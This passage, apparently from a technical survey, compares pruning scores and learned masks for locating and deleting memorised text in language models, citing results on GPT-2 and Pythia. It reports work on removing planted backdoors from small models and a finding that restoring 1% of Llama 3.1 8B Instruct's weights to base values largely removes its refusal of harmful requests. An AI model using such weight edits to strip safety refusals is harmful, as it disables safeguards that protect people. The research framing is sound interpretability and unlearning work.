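Optimal Brain Surgeon adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for a deletion, but it still selects one weight at a time. *Fast as CHITA* (2023) criticises this family of methods for not considering interactions between weights that are removed together. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023) notes that pruning methods commonly calculate the increase in loss and the adjustment to the remaining weights separately for each deleted weight, then add up the results. It instead chooses a group of weights to delete and then calculates a single adjustment for the whole group, which accounts for correlations among the deleted weights.

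Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, include interactions in the choice itself. Let $y_i$ be 1 if weight $i$ goes and 0 if it stays. For a fixed number of deletions, they look for the values of $y$ that minimise

$$\tfrac12\sum_i\sum_j w_iy_i\,H_{ij}\,w_jy_j$$

A pair of weights contributes to the estimated loss only if both are deleted, so the search can pick weights whose effects cancel. Finding the best selection is infeasible for a realistic network, so Yu and colleagues start with one that favours small weights, then repeatedly swap a deleted weight for a surviving one if that lowers the estimated loss by enough. To locate a memorised passage, one could instead select the weights whose deletion would most raise the estimated memorisation loss, including the first-order scores that this formula omits.

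Choosing weights jointly helped most when few weights remained. In a small digit-recognition network, all the methods kept accuracy near 93.9% after removing half of the weights. After removing 98%, joint selection left accuracy at 66.6%, compared with 32.3% for removing the smallest weights. On MobileNet, a larger image network, joint selection made hardly any difference. Compensating for the removed weights helped far more, raising accuracy from 7.6% to 55.1% with 70% of the weights gone.

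Compensation also reduced accuracy in some cases, for example from 66.6% to 55.5% in the digit network with 98% of its weights removed. A plausible reason is that the adjustment was optimal for a quadratic approximation that no longer described the network after such a large change.

### Why curvature is no general cure

A second-order estimate can fail badly for the weights in series. At $a=b=1$, the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of the Hessian are all 1. The diagonal terms correctly predict that removing either weight alone raises the loss by 0.5, and together they predict an increase of 1 for removing both. Including the off-diagonal term raises that estimate to 2. The actual increase is 0.5, so the off-diagonal term makes the estimate worse.

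The estimate is correct for small changes. If both weights shrink by 1%, their product falls by about 2%, and the squared loss is about four times as large as if only one had shrunk. The interaction is therefore positive near the trained weights. But once one weight reaches zero, changing the other no longer affects the product, so the interaction over the full step is negative. The exact formula gives the right answer because it uses the mixed derivative, $2ab-1$, over the whole square. This derivative is 1 at the trained weights but averages −0.5 over the square.

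No better use of the same derivatives would fix this. Another model, with weights $a=b=1$ and loss $\tfrac12(2-a-b)^2$, has the same weights, loss value, gradient and Hessian as the product model. Yet removing both weights raises the loss by 2 in this model and by 0.5 in the product model. Adjusting the remaining weight to compensate for a removal also fails, because Optimal Brain Surgeon would remove $a$ and move $b$ to about 2 in both models, which keeps the sum at about 2 but makes the product 0.

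Derivatives cannot detect backup weights, because the output is constant near $a=b=1$ and derivatives of every order are zero there. In the shared-margin example, the full second-order estimate is 0.213, less than a third of the true 0.675. Its off-diagonal term contributes 0.053, while the actual interaction is 0.349. The model's high confidence on memorised text makes both the gradient and the curvature small, so the Hessian is least informative about the passages that the model predicts most confidently.

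### The number of combinations

Even a perfect formula for pairs would be hard to use on a large model. A model with $n$ weights has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or about $5\times10^{17}$ for a billion weights. Storing one two-byte number for each pair would take about a million terabytes. Measuring each pair by ablation at a thousand runs per second would take about 16 million years.

Pairs are not the end of the problem either. Gong and colleagues use a standard formula to split a joint effect into contributions from groups of every size. In terms of the loss, the contribution that belongs specifically to a group $T$ is

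$$I_T=\sum_{A\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|A|}\Delta(A)$$

where $|T|$ is the number of weights in the group and $\Delta(\varnothing)=0$. Adding $I_T$ over every non-empty group inside $S$ gives $\Delta(S)$ exactly. Suppose three weights of 1 back each other up, with output $\min(1,a+b+c)$. Removing any one or two of them costs nothing, so every pair has an interaction of zero, but removing all three costs 0.5. A search through all the pairs would find nothing.

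Checking a particular set of weights is much easier than finding the right one. One forward pass with the whole set at zero gives its joint effect, however many interactions contribute to it. Testing every pair is also feasible if the list of candidates is short. A list of 16,000 weights contains about 128 million pairs, which would take about a day and a half to test at a thousand runs per second. The list would still have to contain the right weights, and it is likely to leave out backups.

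### Re-scoring after each removal

Re-scoring the remaining weights after each removal, as Maini and colleagues' greedy search does, partly fixes the problem. If each new score is an exact ablation effect, the scores add up to the joint effect by definition. In the shared-margin example, removing $w_1$ has an effect of 0.295 and then removing $w_2$ has an effect of 0.380, for a total of 0.675. If $w_2$ is removed first, its effect is 0.030 and the effect of then removing $w_1$ is 0.645. The total is the same, but each weight's score depends on the order of removal.

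Gradient scores also become more accurate after a weight is removed. The first-order score of $w_2$ is 0.018 at the start. Removing $w_1$ makes the model less confident and raises the score to 0.269, which is much closer to the true value of 0.380 but still below it. Later gradients therefore become more informative as a passage is deleted, although they are computed on an increasingly damaged model rather than the original.

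Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, tested re-scoring on three image networks, using up to 140 rounds of pruning without retraining in between. More rounds greatly reduced the change in the loss. With 140 rounds on a digit-recognition network, first-order scores left a loss change of 1.17, compared with 1.05 for scores that also included diagonal curvature and 2.02 for removing the smallest weights. Recomputing a simple score may therefore be a better use of computation than computing a more elaborate one once. In their network with 9.7 million weights, even 140 rounds meant removing many weights at a time, so the scores still missed many interactions between weights removed in the same round.

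Re-scoring works well in some of the small cases. After $a$ is removed from the cancelling pair, the first-order score for $b$ is −20. Removing $b$ would now lower the loss by only 12, so the score has the correct sign but is too large in magnitude. In the series example, $b$ correctly scores zero once $a$ is gone.

Backups remain a problem because a greedy search has no basis for removing either one first. If it happened to remove $a$, the gradient for $b$ would still be zero, because an output of exactly 1 is at the edge of the flat region. The search would have to remove $b$ to measure its effect.

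Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of components. The change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of its interactions of every order with that set, so they need not be calculated individually. The method needs only two runs per candidate plus two shared runs. But someone has to supply the set to remove, and when Gong and colleagues substituted other sets that did similar damage, the method no longer found the known backups.

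### When adding is a fair approximation

The effects of changing weights separately add up exactly if the loss is linear in the weights over the whole step, or if it splits into parts that each depend on a different weight. The memorisation loss is an average over tokens, so two weights that affect the predictions of entirely different tokens do not interact in it. Their effects on exact match, the measure researchers use to judge success, can still be strongly non-additive. If each weight is necessary for one token, removing either one ends the exact match, so removing both has no greater effect than removing one.

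Vaidyanathan and colleagues found very little interaction between components in transformers compiled from short programs, which store each variable in its own part of the model's internal representation. In 99 of 129 programs, no component showed a measurable interaction with the rest of the model. Trained language models don't separate variables this cleanly, so methods that work on compiled models may not work nearly as well on trained ones.

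Separate scores sometimes add up better when the components are far apart in the network. *Accordion* (2026) describes a model that runs some of its layers a second time, and measures the effect of removing these repetitions. For three adjacent layers, removing the repetitions together had only 15–33% of the summed effect of removing each one separately. For three layers spaced apart, the figure was 96–103%. This can't be a general rule, though. Khemais expects components chosen for their causal role to be, if anything, more likely to interact with distant components than with the feed-forward layer in their own block.

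Interactions can also be numerous and still roughly cancel. A set of 1,000 weights contains 499,500 pairs. Suppose each weight's own effect is 1 and each pair's interaction has size 0.01. If all the interactions are positive, they add up to about 5,000, five times the total of the separate effects. If their signs are random and independent, their sum is typically only about 7 in size. Random signs are a reasonable assumption for weights with little in common, but much less plausible for weights that a ranking has selected because they all support the same passage.

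*Beyond Size* (2023) reports that a pruning score based on a diagonal approximation works well across more than 15 families of language models. This is a fair argument against complicated pruning methods. But pruning only has to find some set of weights the model can do without, and a large model probably has many such sets. Localisation has to find the particular weights that sustain one passage, so errors in estimating their joint effect matter more.

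A useful check is to compare the effect of removing a set of weights all at once with the sum of the effects of removing each weight alone. If the two differ widely, the separate scores are a poor guide to that set. Agreement is less conclusive, because the comparison covers only interactions inside the set. Weights outside the set could still produce the passage, keeping both numbers close to zero.

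## Learned masks compared with one-at-a-time scores

A learned mask is a compromise between testing every possible set of weights, which is infeasible, and ranking weights by separate scores, which can pick the wrong set. Each component gets an adjustable multiplier, the model runs with all the multipliers in place, and gradient descent adjusts them together. Each component's final multiplier therefore depends on the others.

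*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) gives the most direct comparison of learned masks with one-at-a-time scores, using two benchmarks built for it. The paper tests neurons, not single weights, in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models, and leaves out attention layers and embeddings.

### Slimming

Slimming is a pruning method that Chang and colleagues adapted to localisation. It gives neuron $i$ a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the neuron's activation by it. Every mask value starts at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. The method then keeps the model's own weights fixed and minimises

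$$L_{\text{mem}}(m;x)+\lambda\sum_i m_i$$

The first term is the memorisation loss with the mask applied, so minimising it favours masks that let the model recite the passage. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is weighted by $\lambda$ and increases with every neuron left on. A neuron keeps a high mask value only if turning it down would raise the first term by more than it lowers the second. Each neuron's final mask value is its score.

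When Slimming starts, the gradient of the loss for each mask value is the neuron's first-order score with the sign reversed. Slimming therefore starts with the same nearly flat gradients that a simple ranking uses. The penalty then turns neurons down until the model becomes less confident, and the gradients are no longer nearly flat.

Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the margin in favour of the right token, like the ten weights in the earlier example. Removing any one of them raises the loss by only 0.000078. With $\lambda=0.01$, the gradient of the penalty is initially about 220 times as large as the gradient of the loss, so every mask value falls. The ten values stop falling at about 0.46 each, when the margin is about 4.6 and the two gradients balance. The mask value of a neuron that contributes nothing keeps falling to 0.

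The gap between useful and useless neurons appears only after the penalty has gradually reduced the margin. This may be one reason Chang and colleagues found the results sensitive to settings such as $\lambda$ and training length.

Slimming can also find backups. In the earlier example, the output was $\min(1,a+b)$ with $a=b=1$, and exact ablation gave both components a score of zero. Slimming turns both down together until their sum is just below 1, so each ends with a mask value of about 0.5.

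### Hard Concrete

Slimming tends to leave most mask values between 0 and 1, whereas the deletion test switches each neuron fully on or off. This difference can change which components are kept. In the earlier example of cancelling components, $a=5$ and $b=-4$ add up to the target of 1. Slimming would reduce $a$ to about a fifth of its value and switch $b$ off, since that also gives an output of 1. If each component had to be fully on or off, the best choice would be to keep both.

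Hard Concrete, the other mask method, pushes the values towards 0 and 1. Simply rounding them would leave no useful gradient, so the method makes each mask value random and trains the distribution it comes from. Each neuron has a positive parameter $m_i$. At every step, the method draws a number $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculates

$$\hat m_i=\sigma\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{u_i}{1-u_i}+\log m_i\right)\right),\qquad \bar m_i=\min\big(1,\max(0,\;1.2\,\hat m_i-0.1)\big)$$

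where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The second step stretches the range slightly beyond 0 and 1 and then clips it, so $\bar m_i$ is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. The temperature $\beta$ controls how often. If $m_i=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the mask value is exactly 0 about 23% of the time and exactly 1 equally often. With $\beta=0.1$, both figures rise to about 44%. Only the values in between carry a gradient from the loss, so a very low temperature would leave little to learn from.

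The penalty also changes. It is now the expected number of neurons that are at least partly on:

$$R=\sum_i\sigma\left(\log m_i+\beta\log 11\right)$$

The 11 is the ratio of 1.1 to 0.1, the values used in the stretching. The aim is to turn the neuron off, and unlike Slimming's penalty, this one is not reduced if the neuron is left slightly on. After training, the neuron's score is $m_i/(1+m_i)$.

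Ni and colleagues' gates for single weights also use random noise and a sigmoid, but they round the result, whereas Hard Concrete stretches and clips it.

Both of Chang and colleagues' masks are trained to find neurons that are sufficient to recite the passage, but deletion requires finding neurons that are necessary for it. If either of two neurons can sustain a token alone, the best on/off mask keeps only one, which avoids the penalty for keeping the other. Deleting the chosen neuron would then leave the passage intact, because its backup would remain. Slimming's fractional values avoid this problem in the two-neuron example, so a more nearly binary mask is not always a better guide to deletion.

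### Finding text in a known place

For the first benchmark, Chang and colleagues trained models to memorise sentences using only selected weights, so they knew where each sentence was stored. They took 156 sentences defining things that became prominent in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they started from the original model, chose a random 1% or 0.1% of its feed-forward neurons, and trained only their outgoing weights until the average loss on the sentence fell below 0.05.

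Each localisation method then chose a fixed percentage of the neurons in every layer. The table gives recall, the percentage of the trained neurons that each method found, for two of the four models. Integrated gradients used 20 points along its path, exact ablation removed neurons one at a time, and "activation size" ranked neurons by their average absolute activation times the length of their output vector.

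| Method | Pythia-2.8B, 1% trained, top 1% chosen | Same model, top 5% chosen | Smallest GPT-2, 0.1% trained, top 0.1% chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slimming | 37.0 | 61.5 | 58.9 |
| Hard Concrete | 34.3 | 72.1 | 56.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6 | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| Exact ablation | 10.6 | 21.4 | 54.1 |
| Activation size | 7.8 | 30.5 | 11.1 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.1 |

In Pythia-2.8B, where about 3,300 neurons were trained, the masks found about three times as many of the right neurons as integrated gradients or exact ablation did. In the smallest GPT-2, the four methods had similar results when 0.1% of the neurons, or about 37, were trained. A plausible reason is that when so few neurons are trained, each must store more of the text, so removing one has a clearer effect. When 1% were trained, or about 370, Hard Concrete's recall was 49.5% and exact ablation's was 24.9%.

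Choosing the same percentage of neurons in every layer also helped. All the methods gave higher scores to neurons in the lower layers, so ranking the whole model together missed many neurons higher up. In GPT-2 XL with 1% of the neurons trained, whole-model ranking cut Slimming's recall from 19.3% to 5.2%. It could also change the order of the methods. In the smallest GPT-2 with 0.1% trained, it put exact ablation ahead of Hard Concrete, with recall of 57.4% against 51.2%.

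Recall is a slightly unfair measure in this benchmark, because some of the neurons that Chang and colleagues trained may do nothing, and a method would score lower for leaving them out. The group tried to reduce this problem by training fewer neurons, and recall generally rose.

The task is also simpler than locating text learned in ordinary training, since each modified model has to store just one new sentence. When Boglioni and colleagues planted invented personal details in OLMo models, they had to use 5% of the eligible weights, because confining the details to 1% or 2% did not produce usable memorisation in either size of model. Finding one sentence in a small, random set of neurons is therefore decent evidence that a method can detect a planted signal, but weaker evidence that it can find text stored among everything else the model has learned.

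### Deleting text the model memorised naturally

The second benchmark uses passages that models memorised during ordinary training. Chang and colleagues collected 505 for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL. Each Pythia passage has a 32-token prompt and a 48-token continuation. GPT-2's training data is not public, so the group searched by hand for text that GPT-2 XL could reproduce, such as famous speeches, software licences and the signs of the zodiac.

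For each passage, they zeroed the chosen neurons in every layer except the lowest. They then measured accuracy, the share of tokens in the continuation that the model predicted correctly when given the true earlier tokens. They also measured accuracy on the other memorised passages, to see how much the deletion harmed them. Each cell below gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for the target passage and then for the others.

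| Method | GPT-2 XL, 0.5% of neurons | Pythia-2.8B, 0.1% | Pythia-2.8B, 0.5% | Pythia-6.9B, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 / 4.8 | 29.0 / 3.7 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 / 6.4 | 17.4 / 3.3 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
| Exact ablation | 46.1 / 4.8 | 14.8 / 1.1 | 25.9 / 2.5 | Not run |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 / 3.4 | 16.7 / 0.9 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
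| Activation size | 29.5 / 4.7 | 13.0 / 3.1 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 26.8 / 8.1 |

Zeroing random neurons lowered accuracy by at most half a point, so every method found neurons that mattered to the target passage. Zeroing the neurons chosen by the learned masks lowered accuracy the most.

A fall of 57 points may be closer to complete deletion than it sounds. GPT-2 XL still predicts about 42% of the tokens correctly, but a model that sees the true text before each token can guess many tokens even in a passage it never memorised. In Eichin and colleagues' study, Pythia correctly predicted somewhat more than 40% of the tokens in non-memorised sequences. The models and texts differ, though, and 42% is an average, so some passages may be gone while others are almost intact.

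Deleting neurons from a single layer worked much less well than spreading the deletion across layers. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing 0.1% of the neurons in 47 layers removes about 300 neurons. Removing the same number from one layer did less damage to the target passage, except in the lowest layers, where it also badly damaged the other memorised passages. When neurons were chosen by exact ablation, integrated gradients or activation size, removing five times as many from one layer was still less effective than spreading the smaller number across layers. This is good evidence that memorised text in these models depends on many layers.

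The unintended damage was often concentrated in related passages. Deleting one postal address with Hard Concrete also damaged other addresses, and similar overlap occurred among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. A small set of neurons seemed to support recall of both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets. Chang and colleagues note that either the method selected the wrong neurons or the model could be using the same neurons for several passages.

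*Memorization Sinks* gives some reason to think that sharing is part of the answer. In one experiment, repeated text could update only one group of neurons in each feed-forward layer, and other text could update only the rest. The resulting model was worse than an ordinary one even before the neurons reserved for repeated text were removed. Removing them also did more harm to the model's predictions on new text as training continued. Models apparently benefit from neurons that all text can update, so even a perfect localisation method might be unable to delete a passage without harming anything else.

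The masks are much faster than integrated gradients or exact ablation. On one graphics processor, scoring all the neurons in Pythia-6.9B for one passage took about 12 seconds with Slimming, a minute with Hard Concrete, 43 minutes with integrated gradients and about 8.5 hours with exact ablation. At that rate, exact ablation would take nearly six months to score 500 passages, so Chang and colleagues did not run it on this benchmark for the largest model.

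### Do masks win because they consider neurons together?

Chang and colleagues think the masks performed better because they are trained to mask several neurons at once, while the other methods score each neuron separately. The GPT-2 XL result is the strongest evidence for this. Hard Concrete and exact ablation removed the same number of neurons and did the same average damage to other memorised passages, but Hard Concrete reduced accuracy on the target by 11 points more. Exact ablation measures each neuron's separate effect exactly, so a poor estimate of those effects cannot explain the difference.

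In this study, integrated gradients scales all the neurons in a layer together, rather than one at a time, from zero to their normal activations at each position in the text. Its scores therefore reflect interactions within a layer, but not between layers. It was still no better overall than exact ablation on the injection benchmark. Interactions between layers may be the important ones, or the masks may have had some other advantage.

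Joint training did not always help much either. When 0.1% of the neurons were removed from Pythia-2.8B, Slimming lowered target accuracy by 17.4 points and integrated gradients lowered it by 16.7, the only one of six differences that wasn't statistically significant. And when 0.1% of the neurons were trained in the injection benchmark, scoring neurons by activation size found more of them in Pythia-2.8B than exact ablation or integrated gradients did, although activation size doesn't measure a neuron's effect on the passage. How well a method works therefore depends on more than whether it considers neurons jointly.

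The masks also had more settings to tune. For each model in the deletion benchmark, Chang and colleagues used five passages to choose Hard Concrete's temperature, starting values, learning rate, length of training and penalty. Integrated gradients had only one setting, the number of points along its path, and using more than 20 points did not improve the method.

The methods are also difficult to compare because they do different amounts of damage when they remove the same number of neurons. On Pythia-2.8B, removing 0.5% of neurons with integrated gradients lowered accuracy on the target passage by 30.3 points and on other memorised passages by 2.1 points. Removing 0.1% with Hard Concrete lowered them by 29.0 and 3.7 points. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 0.18 with integrated gradients and slightly more, by 0.23, with Hard Concrete. Integrated gradients therefore erased about as much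 of the target with less damage to other text, but it needed five times as many neurons.

At equal collateral damage, Hard Concrete erases more than integrated gradients on one model, about as much on another and less on the third. We can estimate what Hard Concrete would do at other levels of damage by drawing a straight line between its results at 0.1% and 0.5% of the neurons. At the level of damage integrated gradients caused with 0.5% of the neurons, Hard Concrete would erase about 32 points on Pythia-6.9B, almost exactly what integrated gradients erased. On GPT-2 XL, it would erase about 44 points, compared with 40.8 for integrated gradients.

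The right comparison depends on the purpose. Someone who wants the smallest set of neurons that supports a passage should compare the methods at the same number of neurons, where masks are clearly better. Someone who wants to delete the passage should care mostly about the damage, since zeroing 1,600 neurons is no harder than zeroing 320. Even then, masks may be the only option for a thorough deletion. Hard Concrete lowered target accuracy on Pythia-2.8B by as much as 53 points, and Chang and colleagues did not remove enough neurons with integrated gradients to show how much damage would accompany an equally large fall.

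Neither benchmark includes the plain first-order score, which needs the least compute of the approximations and uses a single gradient at the trained weights. The results are evidence against relying on the effects of individual weights, even when those effects are measured exactly, but they do not show how much worse the first-order score would do.

### Masks over single weights

Sakarvadia and colleagues extended the comparison to individual weights. They tested a second-order method and two learned masks alongside the gradient rankings described earlier, using the same small models with planted noise sequences and backdoors.

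Maini and colleagues' greedy search recomputes the gradients after each deletion, but it can't restore a weight it deleted by mistake. This version also ranks weights by absolute gradient, so it may delete weights that were suppressing recitation.

Second-order unlearning uses the score from Optimal Brain Surgeon, $w_i^2/(2[H^{-1}]_{ii})$, but deletes the weights with the *highest* scores. It approximates the inverse Hessian from gradients on the memorised sequences. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if a weight were deleted and the other weights adjusted to compensate, so a weight that others can easily replace gets a low score. But the method doesn't make that adjustment, and it deletes all the chosen weights at once without scoring them again.

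Subnet learns which weights to remove. It gives each weight a score, which is random at first, and then repeats the following steps:

1. Restore the original weights, then zero those with the highest absolute scores in each layer.
2. Run the damaged model on a memorised sequence and calculate the loss.
3. Update the scores so that the next set of deletions will raise this loss.

Like Ni and colleagues' method, Subnet uses hard on/off choices to run the model but smooth ones to calculate the gradient, a technique called a straight-through estimator. Apart from the absolute value, each weight's score changes in proportion to its first-order score in the damaged model. Unlike in the greedy search, a deleted weight can be restored if its score falls behind the others.

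Subnet looks directly for weights whose removal stops recitation, whereas the masks in Chang and colleagues' study look for neurons that are enough to sustain it. This matches the goal of deletion better, but Subnet's objective gives it no reason to spare weights that the model needs for other text. BalancedSubnet adds one. It minimises

$$-(1-c)\,L_{\text{mem}}+c\,L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

where $L_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the loss on non-memorised text and $c$ is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

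The next table gives results for the four-layer language models. The exact ablation and Hard Concrete rows are for neurons, and the other rows are for single weights.

| Method | Noise sequences recited | Perplexity | Backdoors recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 56.9 | 100% | 63.2 |
| Exact ablation | 0% | 57.3 | 100% | 63.0 |
| Hard Concrete | 0% | 69.9 | 100% | 63.0 |
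| Second-order unlearning | 1.3% | 58.9 | 100% | 63.1 |
| Subnet | 0% | 60.4 | 96.8% | 109.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0% | 57.2 | 0% | 71.9 |

BalancedSubnet was the only deletion method that removed the backdoors, but it raised perplexity by 14%. For the noise sequences, exact ablation of neurons did almost as well and caused much less damage than Hard Concrete. In small models that Sakarvadia and colleagues trained on number sequences, however, exact ablation left 29% of the noise sequences in place, while Hard Concrete left only 9%. A learned mask is therefore not reliably better than separate scores, even within one study.

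Further training preserved the language models better than any of the deletion methods did. Five more passes through only the clean text removed all the backdoors and lowered perplexity to 57.6. This took about an hour, compared with 15 minutes for BalancedSubnet. Sakarvadia and colleagues reject this kind of fine-tuning as too slow, which is a fair objection for a large model, but it still sets a standard for the quality of the deletion methods.

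### BalancedSubnet on Pythia

Sakarvadia and colleagues then used Chang and colleagues' passages to test the methods on Pythia. They counted a passage as memorised only if the model reproduced 40 tokens exactly after a 32-token prompt. Second-order unlearning needed too much memory for models of this size, and exact ablation and integrated gradients took too long.

| Method | Pythia-2.8B: recited | Perplexity | Pythia-6.9B: recited | Perplexity |
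|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 22.0 | 89.3% | 19.5 |
| Activation size, neurons | 8.9% | 27.9 | 7.1% | 25.5 |
| Hard Concrete, neurons | 8.7% | 31.8 | 13.7% | 27.0 |
| Greedy search | 4.4% | 32.4 | 1.4% | 34.6 |
| Largest gradients in each layer | 6.9% | 35.5 | 6.1% | 33.1 |
| Subnet | 9.9% | 30.1 | 3.2% | 29.4 |
| BalancedSubnet | 9.1% | 23.0 | 6.5% | 22.7 |

BalancedSubnet offered the best compromise between removing memorised text and limiting the rise in perplexity, though it did not remove the most text. It cut recitation by 83% in the smaller model, where perplexity rose by 5%, and by 93% in the larger one, where perplexity rose by 17%. On Pythia-6.9B it took about four minutes, whereas the greedy search took ten hours.

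Most of the improvement seems to come from protecting ordinary text rather than learning a mask. Subnet, which has no such protection, raised perplexity by 37% and 51%. In the larger model, it did better on both measures than deleting the weights with the largest gradients in each layer. In the smaller one, it did less damage but left more memorised text in place. Activation size, which requires only a forward pass, beat Hard Concrete on both measures in Pythia-6.9B. Chang and colleagues found the opposite when they deleted one passage at a time.

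The tuning also favoured BalancedSubnet. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried 72 combinations of settings for it, 24 for Subnet and only one for the greedy search on Pythia. They reported the combination with the best sum of changes in recitation and perplexity. Trying more combinations gives a method more chances to do well by luck, although the gap in perplexity is probably too large to be explained by luck alone.

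A bigger problem for localisation is how many weights BalancedSubnet deletes. On the Pythia models, BalancedSubnet and Subnet removed roughly 2–10% of the weights, while most other weight-based methods removed less than 0.01%. In Pythia-2.8B, 2% is 56 million weights, or about 110,000 for each of the 505 passages. Sakarvadia and colleagues take the result as evidence that BalancedSubnet locates memorised text precisely. But the model may be able to lose many of those weights without much harm, and Ni and colleagues found that pruning for ordinary text alone greatly reduces recitation. A mask of the same size trained only to protect ordinary text would show how much of the effect is specific to these passages, but the study didn't include one.

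The BalancedSubnet results are thus stronger evidence that weights chosen together can suppress many passages with a modest loss in performance than that the method finds where each passage is stored. Later work on directions in weight space uses BalancedSubnet as a baseline.

### Learning a ranking for every size at once

An ordinary learned mask also depends on a sparsity penalty or number of deletions chosen in advance, and changing that choice means training a new mask. Arora and colleagues avoid this with Matryoshka attribution, which trains one ranking to work at every mask size.

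The method gives each of $N$ components a score $s_i$, starting at zero. At every step, it picks a random budget $k$ and sets the mask values to

$$\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k),\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=k$$

The method finds the constant $c_k$ that makes the mask values add up to the budget. Each component then produces a mixture of its normal output, with weight $\alpha_i$, and its output on a contrasting input, with weight $1-\alpha_i$. The method updates the scores to preserve the original behaviour as well as possible. It uses no sparsity penalty, because the budget already limits the total. Raising the budget raises every mask value, so smaller selections are nested inside larger ones.

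The first update has a close connection to integrated gradients. All the scores are equal at the start, so every mask value is $t=k/N$ and the slope of the sigmoid is $t(1-t)$. Raising one score also lowers $c_k$ and therefore reduces the other mask values. If $e_i(t)$ is the gradient of the loss for component $i$'s mask value and $\bar e(t)$ is the average over all components, the gradient for its score is

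$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i}=t(1-t)\big(e_i(t)-\bar e(t)\big)$$

Averaging this over random budgets gives an integral along a path on which all the components move together. The result is integrated gradients with more weight on the middle of the path, minus the average over the components. This holds for plain gradient descent and a large number of components. After the first update the scores differ, and later gradients come from models in which some components are more active than others. Any advantage over integrated gradients must therefore come from those later steps.

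On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard test of methods for finding the parts of a model behind a behaviour, Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. The score has no upper limit and depends mostly on performance with large sets of components. Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure that rewards small sets, on which integrated gradients sometimes did slightly better than Matryoshka attribution. When trained for a single level of sparsity, two other learned masks, one based on Hard Concrete, did worse on this measure than even a first-order score. The choice between holding the size fixed and comparing across sizes again affects which method looks best.

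Arora and colleagues also applied the method to weights, with one score for each row of a matrix. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its base model to find the changes that made it refuse harmful requests. Restoring the 1% of weights chosen by the learned scores to their base values raised the model's score for helping with such requests from 2.6 to 84.0, and lowered its score for following ordinary instructions only from 74.7 to 71.7. Restoring the 1% chosen by a version of integrated gradients that samples random points on the path raised the first score to only 59.5 and lowered the second to 47.5. The learned ranking was better on both measures with the same number of weights, so this comparison avoids the trade-off that complicates the Pythia results.

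The method's tasks include arithmetic, grammar, multiple-choice questions and refusal. Some depend on general knowledge, but none requires the model to recite training text verbatim. For refusal, the researchers also had a base model without the behaviour to compare against. The nearest equivalent for a memorised passage would be a checkpoint from before the model learned it, which is available for open models such as Pythia but not for most other models.

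## Directions in weight space instead of single weights

A learned mask can choose weights jointly, but it still acts on individual entries in the model's matrices, and their values depend on the coordinates the model uses for its activations. If reciting a passage relies on a pattern spread thinly over a whole matrix, zeroing any one weight removes only a little of the pattern and also disturbs the model's output on other text.

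### How coordinates change the scores

Suppose part of a model multiplies a pair of numbers by

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

A memorised passage produces the input (1, 1), which the matrix turns into (1, 1). Ordinary text produces the input (1, −1), which becomes (3, −3). Let the model's margin in favour of the passage's next token be the sum of the two outputs. The margin is 2, the token's probability is 88%, and the gradient for each of the four weights is −0.119. The first-order scores are therefore

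$$\begin{pmatrix}0.238&-0.119\\-0.119&0.238\end{pmatrix}$$

Zeroing the two highest-scoring weights lowers the token's probability to 12%, but it also shrinks the output for ordinary text to a third of its size. Zeroing individual weights reduces the passage's output to exactly zero only when all four are zeroed.

Now describe each pair of numbers by its sum and its difference, both divided by $\sqrt2$. The same operation becomes

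$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{with scores}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0.238&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

One weight now has the whole score. Deleting it reduces the passage's margin to zero and doesn't affect ordinary text. In the original coordinates, the same deletion turns the entries of $W$ into 1.5 and −1.5, so it changes all four weights and sets none of them to zero. The scores add up to 0.238 in both versions, but how that total is split among the weights depends on the coordinates.

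The deleted pattern is a direction in weight space, meaning a fixed proportion in which many weights change together. Here it is a rank-one matrix, $uv^\top$, which responds to one input pattern, $v$, and produces one output pattern, $u$.

Parts of a real transformer allow this freedom. Inside an attention head, one matrix extracts information from earlier positions and another writes it to the output. Only their product affects the result, so we can change the coordinates between them without changing what the head does. We cannot mix neurons in the same way without changing the calculation, because each neuron applies its nonlinear function to a single number. Rotating the coordinates of a neuron's input changes the score of each incoming weight but not the sum of those scores, so scores for whole neurons are less arbitrary than scores for single weights.

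One way to choose directions is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a weight matrix into rank-one pieces and orders them by how strongly they transform their inputs. The SVD uses only the weights, so it doesn't account for how often the model uses each direction.

### Building coordinates from curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, choose directions by how sharply the loss curves along them. The group works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. For each feed-forward matrix $W$, their method takes six steps:

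1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens from its training mixture. At each position, record the activations $a$ entering the matrix and the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the matrix's outputs. The loss uses next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions.
2. Average the products of activations to get $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$, and the products of gradients to get $G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$.
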